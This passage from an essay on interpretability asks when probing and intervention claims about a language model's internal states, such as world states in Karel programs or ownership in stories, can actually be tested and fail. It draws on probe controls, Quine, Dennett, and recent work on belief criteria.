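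To distinguish these explanations, they changed what the commands meant. The "flip" version swaps "turn left" and "turn right". In the "adversarial" version, "turn right" means "move", "move" means "turn left", and the other three commands also get new meanings. Suppose a robot faces north with no obstacles nearby, and its program is "turn right, move". With the original meanings, it ends one square to the east, facing east. In the flip version, it ends one square to the west, facing west. In the adversarial version, it ends one square to the north, facing west.

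Jin and Rinard ran the same programs with the new meanings, then trained new probes to read the altered states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a new probe should learn the altered meanings as easily as the first probe learned the real ones. The table gives the geometric mean of the current-state scores across the three features.

| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
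|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The real states scored highest with every probe. Equal scores would have left no reason to think the network had computed the states, so the hypothesis could have failed. The gaps were smallest for the probe with two hidden layers, perhaps because a more powerful probe can compute more of the altered states itself.

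The adversarial comparison is partly unfair. In the real language, two of the five commands only pick up or put down markers, which affects none of the three features. In the adversarial version, every command means a turn or a move, so a probe that had to work from a list of commands would have more to keep track of. The flip version doesn't have this problem, so its gaps of 1.7 to 5.9 points are better evidence. Those gaps are small partly because, without obstacles, the flipped path is a mirror image of the real one. Jin and Rinard didn't edit any activations, so their experiment is a control for probes rather than an intervention test.

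### The same control for a story

For a story, the altered states must not be too easy to work out from the real ones. Swapping "open" and "closed" for a bank would be useless, because a probe that can read the bank's real state can read the altered one by reversing its labels.

A better choice might be "lent" and "sold". Suppose a program writes stories in which people lend or sell things to each other, and a probe reads who owns each object at the end. If Anna lent Ben her umbrella, she still owns it, but with the meanings of the two words swapped, Ben does. If the activations hold only the words, new probes should find the altered owners as easily as the real ones. If they hold only the fact that Anna owns the umbrella, a probe can't recover the altered owner from them. Most networks would probably also keep some of the wording, so a researcher should expect the new probes to score lower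 but not fail completely.

This works for stories written by a program, but it is much harder with ordinary prose. Jin and Rinard require that a fair control only reassign existing meanings, without changing how the commands combine. Karel can follow its commands in any order, so an altered program still makes sense. In a story, the follow-up sentence "She asked for it back on Friday" fits a loan much better than a sale, so swapping the verbs for lending and selling makes the story odd. The researcher would also need a rule for how every other sentence affects the state. The passage about Anna and Ben doesn't even have a complete original state to compare with the altered one.

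### Quine's rabbits

The general form of this worry is W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before doesn't settle it, because the linguist can adjust the translation of "same" to suit either choice. Quine argued that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, with no further fact to make one of them correct. The right translation would then be undefined rather than underdetermined.

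Suppose an edit is meant to make Ben, a character in a story, believe that the bank is closed, but the model still has him walk there. The edit may have failed, or Ben may believe that the bank is closed and want some exercise. If the researcher can choose Ben's desires after reading the output, almost any output will fit the intended belief.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which of two good interpretations is right. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that an interpretation can still be better than others if it predicts behaviour using less information than a full list of what happened. One person might describe some behaviour with a simple pattern and many exceptions, and another might describe it with a complex pattern and few exceptions. Both descriptions could be useful, but a pattern that needs a new exception for every case is not.

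Suppose a model gives 100 yes-or-no answers, which take 100 bits to list if yes and no are equally likely each time. An interpretation takes 30 bits to state and gets five answers wrong. There are about 75 million ways to choose five answers out of 100, so identifying the mistakes takes about 26 more bits. The total is about 56 bits, 44 fewer than the list. An interpretation that gets every answer right but takes 150 bits to state is worse than the list. The totals depend on the language used to state the interpretation, so the researcher still has some choice, but a map that memorises its examples gets a higher total.

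### What should count as a belief?

Recent work on whether language models have beliefs proposes further restrictions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applied to a variable for whether a bank is closed, they could require the following:

- **Accuracy:** the variable usually has the right value in texts that settle the question.
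- **Coherence:** raising the probability of "the bank is closed" lowers that of "the bank is open".
- **Uniformity:** the same variable works for other banks, in other kinds of text.
- **Use:** the model relies on the variable when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on a single criterion. An intervention test mainly checks one criterion, use, so a misleading linear map can pass it. Requiring uniformity would make it harder to build a new map for every story, and requiring coherence would limit how freely a researcher could adjust related beliefs. Accuracy can't be checked where the text leaves the answer open, so a researcher has to check it on other texts and assume that the variable means the same thing in both kinds of text.

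Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a more ambitious goal called thought logging, in which a system would record all of an AI system's relevant beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities over time. Such a log could be useful for testing because it would commit the researcher to a claim, such as "the bank is closed, probability 0.7", before the next sentence appears. If the log also recorded desires, the researcher couldn't invent one afterwards to explain a failed prediction. Chalmers presents thought logging as a challenge for current methods, which include probes and philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content.

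Geiger and colleagues discuss the requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong, which bears directly on whether the test can fail. Suppose a network compares a smiling face with a frowning one, treats them as having the same expression, and gives the wrong answer. A researcher could say that the network's variable for "same expression" had the wrong value, or could define the variable as "same expression, or this particular pair", in which case the network made no mistake. To call it a mistake, the researcher has to prefer the simpler variable, even though it fits the network's behaviour slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler variables may also lead to better predictions.

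### When can a chosen state fail?

The choice of variables doesn't have to be unique to be testable. Suppose a researcher claims that a model tracks who owns each object in a story. The claim can fail under these conditions:

1. The researcher writes down the possible owners, the outputs that should change after each edit, and the outputs that should stay the same before running the test.
2. The unedited model already answers questions about ownership correctly.
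3. The researcher limits the kind of map, fits it to one set of stories, and then leaves it unchanged for stories with new people, objects and events.
4. The same procedure gets an equal chance to find nonsense, such as ownership in an untrained network, or a rule that ownership controls the weather.
5. After a failure, the researcher doesn't save the claim by redefining ownership or giving a character a new motive.

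Suppose the edits produce the expected answer in 95 percent of the original stories but only 50 percent of the new ones. Then the claim that the variable works across stories has failed. Now suppose the edits also reach 95 percent in the new stories, but a map that makes ownership control the weather reaches 94 percent. The model may still track ownership, but the test provides no evidence that it does.
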